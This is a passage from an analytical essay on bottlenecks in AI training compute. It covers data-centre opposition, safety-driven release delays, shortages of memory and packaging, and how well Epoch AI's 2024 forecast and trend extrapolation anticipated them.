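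Local opposition works more slowly and is harder to measure. BloombergNEF's count of 20 US cancellations in a year was small compared with the number of projects going ahead, and developers may move a cancelled data centre to another county. The count also leaves out projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. For a national forecast, opposition matters most if it pushes developers towards places with longer waits for power.

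Developers themselves paused or slowed some work on safety grounds in 2026. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra to add testing after it found that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. Such a decision does not change the world's stock of chips, and the developer can use the free chips to serve customers, but it can postpone a training run. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a one-month delay makes the largest run at any given date about 11% smaller, and a six-month delay halves it.

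These decisions also make the signs of a shortage harder to interpret, because chips idle during a safety review look the same in the data as chips idle for lack of power. Unlike a turbine shortage, however, such a pause can end in a day.

### Would another method have foreseen more?

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI correctly identified packaging and memory as constraints and warned that power could hold back large training runs. It treated wafers as comparatively plentiful, which was right for 2024 but not for the 3 nm process in 2026. It recognised that HBM competed with ordinary DRAM, but did not predict that this competition would nearly quadruple the price of some computer memory. The forecast was for 2030 and did not give the order in which shortages would occur before then, and a different input could still be the limit by 2030.

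Its largest omission was how developers would divide their computing. It assumed that 80% would go to training, which left little for experiments or for rapid growth in customers. This made the feasible size of a run a poor guide to what OpenAI would do in 2025, although it didn't change what was feasible.

Trend extrapolation had mixed success. Extending the growth between GPT versions would have predicted 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, far more than it used, although models of about that size seem to have arrived a year later. The broader trend held up better. Epoch AI still finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs, so growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. None of these trends could have shown that memory would become scarcer than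 packaging.

A system-level model could in principle have predicted more of the sequence. It would have shown the shortage moving from packaging to memory as packaging expanded, the price of ordinary DRAM rising, and the new factories being delayed until 2027 or 2028. It could also have included the trade-off between training models and serving users. GPUs can't serve customers while they are training a model, and four months on 100,000 GPUs is worth up to $1 billion at the rental prices Infobae uses. When customers are already hitting usage limits, developers have a stronger reason to keep training runs small.

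No published model did this. GATE combines all the bottlenecks in a single cost. A more detailed model built in 2023 would have required an estimate of how quickly memory output responds to prices, and there was almost no relevant data. It would also have missed the reasoning methods of 2024, because nobody had yet shown how much they could save. A component forecast that Epoch AI updated every few months, with separate figures for China and for the largest US companies, would probably have shown the constraint moving from packaging to memory, with much less work. It would have depended more on current prices and lead times, which were available, than on a better theory of the industry.
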